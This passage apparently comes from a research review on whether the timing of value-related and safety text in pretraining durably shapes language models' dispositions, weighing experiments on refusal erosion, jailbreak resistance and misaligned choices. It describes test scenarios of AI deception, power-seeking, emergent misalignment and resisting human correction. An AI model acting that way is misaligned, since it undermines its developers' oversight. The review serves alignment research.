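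If training continues, the rest of the last gradient's effect arrives within a few dozen steps, so this extra effect from memory should mostly vanish early in C. It can still distort a test at t = 0. Sweeney compared two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, comparing one run of each would have given the opposite of the average result about 44% of the time.

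### Critical learning periods

A kitten with one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye, while covering an adult cat's eye does much less harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They blurred the training photographs at first and then trained the network on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error rate was up to three times as high as without it.

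Another experiment in the same study limited the blur to 40 passes and varied when it began. The blur did the most harm about 30 passes into training and little or none later. Recency cannot explain this, because the early blur was no closer to the final test than the late blur. The learning rate schedule does not explain it either, because the critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate.

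If dispositions worked this way, later training could not fully undo the effects of early material. But the type of early material mattered, since turning the photographs upside down or shuffling their labels at the start of training did no lasting harm. Blur removes the fine detail from which a network builds its basic features, whereas an upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures. Text about honesty shares its grammar and most of its vocabulary with other text, so leaving it out of early training seems closer to turning photographs upside down than to blurring them. This analogy suggests that a model could catch up later, but Achille and colleagues measured accuracy, and a disposition might not recover in the same way.

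*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) reproduced critical periods in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Two pathways in the network process the same input and compete to learn its features. When the researchers blocked one pathway early in training, the other learned all the features, and the blocked pathway did not regain its share after they reopened it. Blocking it late had a negligible effect. The competition was stronger in deeper networks. The two pathways' contributions add up to the same output regardless of which pathway learned the features, so training order can permanently change a network's internals without changing its behaviour on the task.

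Evidence from language is mixed. People usually find a second language harder to learn after early childhood, and they rarely lose a first language that they stop hearing after that age. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, did not find these effects in ordinary language models. The effects appeared only when they added a term, partway through training, that made the models less able to change. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found that speech models kept traces of a first language after training switched abruptly to another, even though nothing had been added to make them less able to learn. These findings are compatible, because a model can lose proficiency in a language and still keep traces of it.

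Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report a "primacy bias", in which early material makes a model worse at learning what comes later. In small image classifiers, early training on randomly labelled pictures reduced later accuracy on the real task, but the effect almost disappeared in wide enough networks. They also trained language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, some on English for the first half of training and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. All of them trained mostly on English in the second half. At every size, the models that had not started with English ended with a higher loss on English than those that had.

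Harwani and Zheng attribute this to limited capacity, since they also gave the larger models more data. But the English-first models saw at least twice as much English in total, so the models differed in dose as well as order. Harwani and Zheng considered each half long enough for the models to learn most of what they could, which makes the difference in dose less important but does not eliminate it. Swapping the order of equal blocks of English and German would.

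### Settling into one region of the loss landscape

Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of all the parameters. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) explains that order does not affect the final solution if the landscape is a single bowl, but can determine which valley a model ends up in if there are several. The first claim requires the bowl to have a single lowest point, because a flat floor would preserve a gap between models trained in different orders, just as a third stage with no pull would.

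Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when image classifiers commit to a valley. They copied a network partway through training and finished training the two copies with the same images in different random orders. They then averaged the two sets of parameters in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between the networks, and measured

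barrier = highest error on the line − mean error of the two networks

A barrier close to zero means both networks are in the same low-error region. For copies made at the start of training, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. The barrier disappeared for copies made after 1.5–3% of training in two networks on a small dataset, and after 16–20% in two larger networks on ImageNet.

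This predicts that a change in order has a lasting effect only if it happens before the model settles. After that, both orders should lead to the same region, and further training should shrink the difference unless it lies in a direction where the loss is flat. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that changing a single parameter at the start of training could send two otherwise identical runs into different regions. The same change had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that branches from different early runs ended up in separate regions even when they split off at the same time and then trained on the same data in the same order.

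Branches of a well-trained checkpoint share this early history, which makes large order effects less likely. But Frankle and colleagues only reshuffled the same data, and swapping whole blocks is a larger disturbance. Kwok and colleagues found that a network that is stable under ordinary shuffling can still end up in a different region after a large enough disturbance.

Language models may also settle less firmly than image classifiers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that text classifiers fine-tuned on the same task formed separate clusters with high barriers between them. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster mostly ignored word order on unusual test sentences, while those in another relied on rules of thumb about syntax. These tendencies are close to dispositions, because ordinary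 accuracy scores can miss them. However, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found no significant barrier at any checkpoint between two models trained on a sequence of tasks, one with GRPO and the other with a very different method.

Two models can behave differently even when the loss barrier between them is low. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measured how sharply the loss landscape curves between branches of one run. Differences in curvature persisted even for branches that split too late to have a loss barrier between them. These differences may confine each branch to its own part of a shared valley, so training order could still have a small lasting effect after the loss barriers are gone.

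### Loss of plasticity and fragility after long pretraining

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new material, and losing it differs from forgetting old material. According to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), Dohare and colleagues found in 2024 that image networks tend to lose plasticity after long training on changing data, and that smaller networks lose it sooner.

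Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its error fell. Training on the other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The slowdown began after the first cycle in a model with 5 million parameters and after the seventh in one with 83 million. The three models they trained on a constant mixture of the languages also lost plasticity, so switching between languages cannot be the only cause.

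For a model with P parameters, they estimated that plasticity loss begins after

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83 blocks of 5 billion tokens

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the start by a factor of about 1.8. Their formula places the start at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The largest model they trained had only 314 million parameters, so these figures extrapolate far beyond the models they tested.

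If late material changes a model less, early exposure should have a lasting advantage. But plasticity declines over hundreds of billions of tokens, so it would be almost the same during two consecutive 1-billion-token blocks, and swapping them should make little difference. The decline matters more when comparing exposure near the start of pretraining with exposure near the end.

Long pretraining may also make a model fragile. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that 1-billion-parameter models performed worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent sign of this at that length. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues regard this fragility as a form of plasticity loss, and both results match their extrapolation.

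Experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest another explanation, that small changes disrupt a heavily trained model more easily. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model BERT from different points in pretraining. On two of five tasks, the final checkpoint was the least stable, meaning slightly altered copies ended up with the highest barriers between them. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some tests of a larger model, OLMo, on mathematics problems.

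Fragility alone does not favour either order when both branches have had the same total training before C begins, but it could magnify a small difference between the branches. If C pushes two nearly identical branches into different regions, that would be a latent order effect.

### Reversion towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al.) proposes that fine-tuned models tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. If so, post-training would dominate at first, but pretraining would regain influence as training continued. This tendency alone would not favour either of two blocks that both came during pretraining. The same pattern could also arise because models see much more text in pretraining than in post-training.

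Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, analyse how fine-tuning can reverse earlier alignment. They split the change in a model's chance of giving an aligned answer into a driving force, which depends on the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers. In their simplest case, the rebound force is

−p₊ × (sum of a_i²) + p₋ × (sum of n_j²)

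Here p₊ is the chance of an aligned answer and p₋ the chance of any other. The a_i are the shares of each aligned answer among the aligned answers, and the n_j are the corresponding shares among the others. Suppose p₊ is 0.9 and the other answers are spread evenly over ten wordings. If the aligned answers use two wordings equally often, the rebound is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44. If they use ten equally often, it is −0.08. A model that always refuses in the same few words should therefore lose the habit more easily. The researchers' experiments with more and less varied training data were consistent with this.

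The rebound depends on the model's current state and the new data, not on which behaviour came first, so it is not a fixed pull back to pretraining. If the new data match the model's current answers exactly, the driving force cancels the rebound and nothing changes. The formula works in both directions, so a strongly misaligned model would rebound towards alignment. However, the theory describes small updates and assumes that the way one example affects another stays roughly stable, which is less likely to hold over a long training run.

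Huang and colleagues also found that after the visible effects of alignment training had weakened, models exposed to alignment data again became aligned faster than they had the first time. They observed this in tests of safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly more broadly. Two branches could therefore give equally unsafe answers at t = 0 and still differ in how quickly they improve when C contains safety examples, which would be a latent order effect.

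## Experiments that vary when value-related text enters pretraining

Theory does not settle whether early text has a lasting influence on a language model's dispositions, and few research teams have had the computing power to test this in pretraining. In three experiments on values, the "early" models received value-related text throughout pretraining, while the "late" models received it only from some later point to the end. No model received the text only early in pretraining, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of starting early from the effect of spreading the text over a longer stretch of training.

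### Reflections from the first token or only in midtraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* introduces a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and the use of power. A separate language model wrote a short first-person reflection, based on the constitution, on each of 51.4 million web documents, about a tenth of the training documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training mixture. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was a random sample of benign text, so that the model being trained would not learn to reflect only on harmful subjects.

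One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining (the final stage, in which the learning rate fell to zero), and a third in both. Two baselines had no reflections: an ordinary model and one that did not learn from the harmful documents. All five then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers that followed the constitution and used the same reflective voice. The researchers ran the experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens and again with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens.

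A multiple-choice test of 678 scenarios measured how often each model picked the one action in four that followed the constitution. A set of two-choice dilemmas, which the training did not target, measured how often each model picked a risky action such as deceiving someone or seeking power. Eight collections of harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), measured how often each model complied.

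The early-start model chose the risky action on the dilemmas less often than the midtraining-only model, by about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger. Its advantage on the harder constitution questions also grew with scale, from about 7 points to 14. Adding reflections only in midtraining did not improve choices on the dilemmas.

Introducing reflections early gave no extra resistance to jailbreaks. All three models trained on reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the baselines, but the two that were trained on them during midtraining did best, which the researchers tentatively attribute to recency. When the researchers removed from each model's parameters the direction most closely associated with refusing, resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every model, but the early-start models still did better on the dilemmas. Refusing harmful requests and choosing well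 in a dilemma therefore seem to be separate dispositions, and the better training order for one may be worse for the other. However, in dilemmas about resisting human correction, the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices.

To test whether the advantage would last, the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model got worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, but the early-start models stayed ahead. Compliance with plainly worded harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and an early start gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples brought compliance back to about 2% and undid most of the other damage. These results are evidence of durability only over a short stretch of further training, because 60,000 examples are very little compared with 500 billion tokens.

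### An advantage that appeared after fine-tuning

Most of the early-start advantage appeared only after fine-tuning. At the end of pretraining, the larger early-start model made risky choices 2.8 points less often than the ordinary model. After identical fine-tuning, the gap was 18.2 points. Midtraining alone had little effect before or after fine-tuning, so the gap between early and late reflections must have grown in much the same way, which is the pattern of a latent order effect.

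However, the researchers presented the questions as plain text before fine-tuning and as a conversation afterwards, so some of the growth may come from the change in format.

The advantage also depended on the fine-tuning data. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced the rewritten answers with the original ones, the values from pretraining no longer showed up in the model's responses to the dilemmas. The researchers think fine-tuning has to connect the assistant with the voice the model learned in pretraining. A team that used ordinary conversations as the shared material C might therefore have concluded that introducing value-related text early makes no difference.

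### Differences other than timing

The midtraining-only model processed each annotated document twice, first without the reflection during ordinary pretraining and then with the reflection added in midtraining. In midtraining, it trained only on predicting the reflections, with the documents as context. The early-start model processed each document once and learned to predict the document and the reflection together.

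This difference may matter more than the extra reading. In a separate experiment at the smaller scale, the researchers gave a model reflections from the start but did not train it to predict the harmful documents around them. It scored close to the ordinary model on the constitution questions. Reflections may therefore work poorly when the model is not learning the surrounding text at the same time, as with the midtraining-only model. That model's weak results could then come partly from the training method rather than the late start, although, unlike the model in the separate experiment, it had learned the documents earlier.

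Judging by the step count, the late model still saw the tenth of the general text due in the ordinary final stage, although the appendix describes midtraining with reflections as a replacement for that stage. Midtraining ran for 72,895 steps of 960 sequences each, or 70 million sequences. That is close to the combined total of about 71 million for the 51.4 million annotated documents and the roughly 20 million sequences of other text due in that stage.

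The learning rate also differed, averaging half its peak during midtraining and about 95% of its peak over the whole of pretraining. This would by itself give late reflections about half the weight of early ones. But midtraining with reflections took nearly three times as many steps as ordinary midtraining, and reflections made up a larger share of the text at each step. Both of these changes favour the late model, so it is hard to tell which model had the advantage overall.

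With this study's settings, weight decay would have shrunk the direct contribution of an update made halfway through pretraining to about a tenth of its original size by the end. The early-start model also kept receiving reflections until the last step, so much of its advantage could have come from the second half of training.

Finally, the researchers trained each version only once at each scale, and their error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. The five versions also weren't independent. The midtraining-only model branched off from the ordinary model, and the model with reflections in both places branched off from the early-start model. If one of those two long runs was unusual by chance, both models that came from it would be affected.

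At the smaller scale, all five versions scored within 4.3 points of one another on the dilemmas, so a 4-point advantage there means little. A 19-point advantage is much harder to dismiss, although the study did not measure how much the scores of 3-billion-parameter models vary between seeds. The advantage appears to grow with scale, but this comparison covers only two model sizes, and the larger models also trained on five times as much text.

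### Documents about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues had much more success with late exposure. They generated news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well, and a second set in which it behaves badly. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Some models received the synthetic documents throughout, and others received them only in midtraining. A third group received them only at the end, during an extra billion tokens of training split evenly between synthetic documents and repeated midtraining text.

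In the test, each model chose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on 2,671 such questions, before and after identical post-training with SFT and DPO. The tests after post-training used no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question).

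| Synthetic documents | Tokens of them | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good behaviour, at the very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
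| Bad behaviour, at the very end | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, the documents added latest had the strongest effect in both directions. After post-training, the good-behaviour model with documents throughout went from worst of the three to best, because its rate of misaligned choices rose by only 4 points, compared with 18 for the midtraining-only model and 14 for the model with documents at the very end. This could mean that early exposure lasts longer. But that model also had eleven times as many synthetic tokens, and a model that starts at 0.9% misaligned choices has far more room to get worse than to improve.

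The final difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is also small, at about 1.2 times its standard error. That standard error reflects variation between eight ways of wording the questions, but not between training runs. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two scored 9.3% and 9.4%. In a parallel set of models, trained on text without most of the ordinary web's discussion of AI, the model that got the documents at the end (11.9%) did better than the one that got them throughout (15.6%). That ranking reversed under other system prompts, so neither schedule was reliably better in these results.

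The two late schedules used the same 500 million synthetic tokens, so quantity cannot explain the difference between them. After post-training, the later schedule scored 15.2% and the earlier one 24.2%, where lower is better. However, synthetic documents made up half of the final billion tokens in the later schedule and only about 1% of midtraining in the earlier one. The final stage also restarted the learning rate near its earlier peak.

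Surprisingly, the model trained on the bad-behaviour documents throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 26.9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34.9% for the model never trained on them. The models trained on them late did worse than the unexposed model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier for post-training to target. However, the model exposed throughout pretraining had already begun to improve at the start of midtraining, while it was still being trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems, and they have no clear explanation for that.

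The large improvement, from 44.7% to 9.2%, comes from adding documents, so it is not evidence about order. The effect was much weaker when Tice and colleagues instead used stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. They had written the successful documents around the same scenarios as the test questions. The improvement carried over to 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents, so the models had not just memorised answers. However, those questions still concerned the same sort of AI risk. Isolating order would require adding the same number of the same documents, at the same concentration, at different points in training.

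Post-training partly undid the gains from the good-behaviour documents even though it included safety examples. Tice and colleagues think this happened because those examples mostly dealt with harmful requests from users, while the synthetic documents dealt with deception and power-seeking by AI systems. They also report that the models' tendencies persisted through further fine-tuning that was not meant to affect safety. The documents' effect on a separate test of personality traits such as narcissism was less durable, and post-training removed most of it.

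These results are hard to reconcile with those of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, in which midtraining alone did not improve results on the dilemmas. This may be because Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems making the kind of choice the test presented. The reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* were comments on ordinary web pages, so a model had to apply their values to situations it had not read about. Late exposure may be enough to teach a model how an AI system acts in a familiar scenario, while broader values may need more varied practice. Nobody has tested this by training models on both kinds of text on the same schedules.

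### Starting safety training later

Sam and colleagues varied the starting point more finely. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text from which they had removed harmful material. They introduced reworked versions of that material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and trained a fourth model on safe text throughout. Some reworked passages explained why a behaviour was dangerous, and others were conversations in which an assistant refused a request. In one set of models, they also scattered a special tag through harmful passages so that a model would learn to predict the tag when text was becoming harmful.

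The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated the models' answers. With ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most probable, starting at 20% or 60% usually produced the safest models. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was usually best. SafeBeam develops ten possible answers at once and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to be followed by the harmful tag.

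Even this pattern had exceptions. Sam and colleagues attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. Under SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted better than the one that started at 0%, while under ordinary sampling the starting point made no noticeable difference. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the best starting point under ordinary sampling was about 20%, earlier than before. Only some of the study's results show that earlier safety training works better, though both *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* and Feng and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim.

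SafeBeam only works if the model predicts the tag accurately. Models that start seeing the tag earlier see it more often, which may be why SafeBeam works better with an early start. Consistent with this, Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish safe from harmful text using the models' internal activations, and the classifiers did best on models that had seen the tag from the start.

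The same problem affects the whole experiment, because later starts leave fewer tokens for the safety material: all 600 billion for a start at 0%, 480 billion at 20%, and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the results do not rise steadily with the amount of safety material, which suggests to them that timing has an effect of its own.

Their reply rules out only the simplest explanation based on dose, that more safety material always makes a model safer. The effect of dose could instead rise and then fall. The reworked text teaches a model to refuse, but it also teaches the model about harmful subjects. If the first lesson levels off while the second continues, a moderate amount will be best. Let d be the share of training that includes safety material, and suppose that the percentage of attacks that succeed is

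40 − 50d + 40d²

whatever the timing. The model that starts at 0% has d = 1 and an attack success rate of 30%. Starting at 20% gives 25.6%, starting at 60% gives 26.4%, and never starting gives 40%. The two middle starting points come out best, much as in the study's results with ordinary sampling, even though timing has no effect in the formula.

No analysis of the existing models can settle this, because each starting point was tested with only one amount of safety material. A better experiment would give all three models the same total amount as the model that starts at 60% of training, by using safety material at 40% of its usual density when starting at 0% and at 50% when starting at 20%. All three would continue to train on it until the end.

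The ranking of the models that started at 0% and 20% may also be due to chance. The study's error bars on attack success come from five "seeds", but these appear to be five sets of answers sampled from one model rather than five pretraining runs. If the two models differ only slightly, their ranking could easily change in a second pretraining run.

### Equal amounts, divided between early and late training

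Feng and colleagues controlled the dose directly, although they studied capabilities rather than values. They first pretrained models on general web text, then trained them on a target subject such as music, and finally fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. Most of their models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. They measured prediction error on music right after the music training (the immediate loss) and again after the chemistry training (the retained loss).

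In one experiment, researchers mixed between 0% and 100% of the music data into pretraining, and later trained every model on music until it stopped improving. Loss on music was then almost the same for all the models, but after the chemistry training it was lower for those that had seen more music during pretraining.

That experiment gave some models more music in total. In a second experiment, every model saw the music data once, with a share λ of it in pretraining and the rest in a later music stage. As λ rose, the immediate loss got worse but the retained loss, measured after further training, got better, so the order effect changed sign. Recency alone cannot explain this, because the models that forgot more had seen more of the music late.

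Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes. They reason that a dedicated stage fits the model closely to the subject, while early exposure makes what it learns less fragile. Suppose, as an invented example, that for λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 the immediate losses are 1.50, 1.53 and 1.62, and the retained losses are 1.80, 1.72 and 1.70. A developer who cares equally about both would choose the middle split, because its losses total 3.25, compared with 3.30 and 3.32 for the extremes.

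Their description of retained loss is inconsistent. They write that raising λ consistently lowered retained loss, which would make λ = 1 the best choice by that measure alone, yet they also place the optimum between the extremes. Their claim of an intermediate optimum is well supported only if both kinds of performance matter.

The schedules had the same dose of music but differed in other ways. Early music was mixed with web text and made up no more than about 3% of the total, while late music was undiluted. A model with λ = 1 skipped the music stage, so it had less total training before chemistry and one fewer learning-rate cycle. Early exposure may protect a capability because it is early, because it is diluted, or because the model trains on the subject alongside other material.

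*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence at a larger scale. The researchers mixed specialised text on music, chemistry or mathematics into 200 billion tokens of pretraining, repeating it many times, and then fine-tuned each model on the same text. With 300 million tokens of specialised text, models that saw it from the start predicted new text in the subject better than models that saw it only in fine-tuning, and they forgot less of their general knowledge. The models that saw the text from the start had also seen it more often, but extra passes would not have helped the others, because the researchers fine-tuned until the results stopped improving.

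In one experiment by Baek and colleagues, which used only 30 million tokens of music, introducing the music in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than including it from the start. This result conflicts with their advice that developers add specialised data "as early in training as possible". They attribute it to excessive repetition, but their lightest early schedule repeated the data no more than the late one did. A 0.1% share of 200 billion tokens and a 1% share of 20 billion both come to 200 million tokens, or about seven passes through the data. The late schedule did better with the same number of music tokens, so either timing or concentration must have mattered.

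### Why early exposure might protect a capability

Feng and colleagues explain the latent benefit with a simplified network that has two layers and no nonlinear steps. The strength of each feature in such a network is the product of two parameters, u and v. If the task requires a strength of s, and the loss is (uv − s)²/2, one training step changes the parameters by

change in u = −η v (uv − s)

change in v = −η u (uv − s)

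If u and v are both zero, they stay zero no matter how long training lasts, so a feature that is absent when the music stage begins stays absent.

The model has three groups of features. Some are useful at the same strength for every subject. Others are shared between subjects but need different strengths, so improving them for music makes them worse for chemistry. The rest are active only on music. General web text never activates the music features, so a model without early exposure does not learn them. In the music stage, it can improve only by adjusting the shared features, which chemistry training later changes. A model with early exposure can store some of what it learns in the music features, which chemistry training does not change.

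In this theory, a small share of music in pretraining can be enough for the model to learn a music feature. Mixing in a share α of music reduces the feature's effective strength from β to αβ, and the model learns the feature if αβ exceeds a threshold. If β = 5 and the threshold is 0.1, a 3% share gives 0.15, which is enough. Once the model has learned the feature, moving more of the music into pretraining adds less protection and leaves less for the dedicated stage. This is a reason to expect an intermediate share to work best, whatever the measured retained losses show.

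Real networks start with small random parameters and have nonlinear steps, so a missing feature can still develop later. The theory's most important assumption is that chemistry never activates the music features, which is plausible because chemistry and musical notation have little in common. But a disposition such as honesty affects behaviour across many situations, so almost any later training on conversations would involve it, and would probably either strengthen or overwrite it.

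The experiments with larger models give some reason for this caution. At 1 billion parameters, early exposure still helped models retain music. But it did not noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks, and learning the next subject. FLAN is closer than music to a general way of behaving. The FLAN result may not generalize, though, because early exposure did help with a more modern instruction collection that included conversations and safety examples.

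Feng and colleagues also looked for this pattern in OLMo 2, a publicly available model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned its instruction-trained version on chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction training. It forgot roughly a quarter as much on examples that the original pretrained model had already predicted well as on examples that the pretrained model had predicted less well, even though the instruction-trained version had predicted both groups equally well. This fits the idea that early familiarity protects later learning. But the researchers did not control what was in the pretraining data, and some examples may be both easier to predict and harder to forget because they use common words and simple formats.

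## Experiments that reorder the last stages of training

None of the pretraining experiments on values gave a model value-related text early and then stopped. Experiments on the last stages of training take less compute, and one of them did this. Lu and colleagues trained several branches of one checkpoint and swapped the order of two blocks of text in two of them. This is the closest counterpart so far to a study of siblings.

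### Six branches of one checkpoint

Lu and colleagues started with a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, saved after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They made six branches and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a single source, a stretch they call the final window. The six sources were general web text, web text filtered differently, writing about values and how AI systems should behave, safety text, mathematical web pages, and synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers, and then criticised or revised the drafts.

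All six branches then had the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Last came the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers, which rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety. Training of this kind tends to weaken refusals as a side effect, and Lu and colleagues measured by how much:

refusal erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO

protection = erosion in the general web branch − erosion in the branch of interest

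Measuring the drop in refusal rate distinguishes a branch that keeps refusing from one that only started with a higher rate. The table gives average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe part of XSTest). It includes a baseline that went straight from the checkpoint to SFT.

| Final window | Refusal after SFT | Erosion | Refusal after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
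| None | 87.6% | 37.8 | 49.8% |
| General web text | 89.5% | 32.2 | 57.3% |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 | 64.2% |

The safety branch started 1.3 points below the web branch and ended 6.9 points above it, so its protection was 8.2 points. Most of that came from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe prompts. Protection was 16.2 points on XSTest, 5.2 on BeaverTails and 3.3 on AdvBench. The baseline lost more than either branch, so some of the stability seems to come from extra pretraining of any kind.

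Filtered web text and mathematics gave no protection, and the writing about values generally gave none either. That writing contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety branch was probably not just copying stock refusals. The result for the synthetic educational text is harder to explain. That text had no connection with safety, yet after DPO its branch's refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's.

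### How well the branches matched before DPO

The latent effect depends on the branches being alike after SFT. Lu and colleagues report that no branch differed significantly from the safety branch at that point, but with three runs of each, a test could easily miss a difference of a point or two. The comparison with the web branch came close to significance (p = 0.069). Their test of all six branches together gave an F statistic of 3.3, above the 5% threshold of about 3.1 for six groups of three, so the branches were similar but not identical. This barely weakens the main result, because the safety branch had a lower starting rate than the web branch.

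A more serious possibility is that the refusal rate was too coarse to show an existing difference. The models always chose their most probable next token, and a reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" near the start, so a model that almost complied would score the same as one that was far from complying. The safety branch may therefore have had a stronger tendency to refuse all along, which was hidden when SFT brought every branch's refusal rate close to 90%. Lu and colleagues compared the two branches along the activation direction most associated with refusal, but it did not cleanly separate them. They did rule out the simplest explanation, that DPO had barely changed the safety branch, because the parameters of both branches moved by the same relative amount, about 0.17%.

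### Swapping two blocks of text

Comparing safety text with web text shows that content matters. To test order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. Both branches then went through SFT and DPO as before.

| Test | Erosion with safety text last | Erosion with safety text first |
|---|---|---|
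| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

The branch that ended with safety text lost 15 points less. The branch with safety text first did no better than the branch that had only general web text, so 500 million tokens of ordinary text were enough to remove the benefit. The two branches with safety text had the same material in the same amounts, so dose cannot explain the gap between them.

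Lu and colleagues report the erosion for these two branches but not their starting refusal rates, which determine whether the order effect grew or shrank. If both branches refused 88% of harmful requests after SFT, the order effect grew from zero to 15 points, which would make it latent. If the safety-last branch had instead started at 75% and the safety-first branch at 90%, the same erosion would have left both at about 54%, and the order effect would have disappeared. The first case is much more likely because the six main branches all started within a few points of one another.

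### What the three seeds repeated

Each result is an average over three seeds, with small error bars (the 8.2 points of protection have a standard deviation of 0.9). But Lu and colleagues repeated only SFT, DPO and the tests with each seed. They trained each final window once and started all three later runs from the resulting model, so the three runs are not independent tests of the window's effect. If one window turned out unusually well by chance, all three of its runs would share the advantage, and the error bars would not reflect it.

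Other runs partly fill this gap for the contrast between safety text and web text. Lu and colleagues rebuilt the safety window using each text once, where the original had repeated a smaller collection 2.3 times. The new branch lost 7.9, 30.1 and 35.3 points on the three tests, close to the original's 7.2, 28.0 and 35.7 in the same round of testing. They also repeated the contrast on another 1-billion-parameter model, Pythia, and found 14.8 points of protection, although the safety branch started nearly 5 points lower. No similar runs support the swap result, which rests on one pretraining run in each order, from one checkpoint.

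### Other kinds of post-training, and smaller doses

The protection also appeared when GRPO replaced DPO. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train the post-SFT web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. When a smaller set of human preferences replaced the original DPO data, both branches lost much less and the protection shrank to 2.3 points. None of these experiments included the two swapped branches, so they extend the finding about content but not the one about order.

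The effect also faded when the final window was a smaller share of all training.

| Checkpoint | Final window as a share of earlier training | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The first figure differs from 8.2 because these averages include test prompts that overlap with the safety text. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to relative dose. As evidence, they shortened the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint and found that 50 million tokens had a clear effect but 5 million had almost none.

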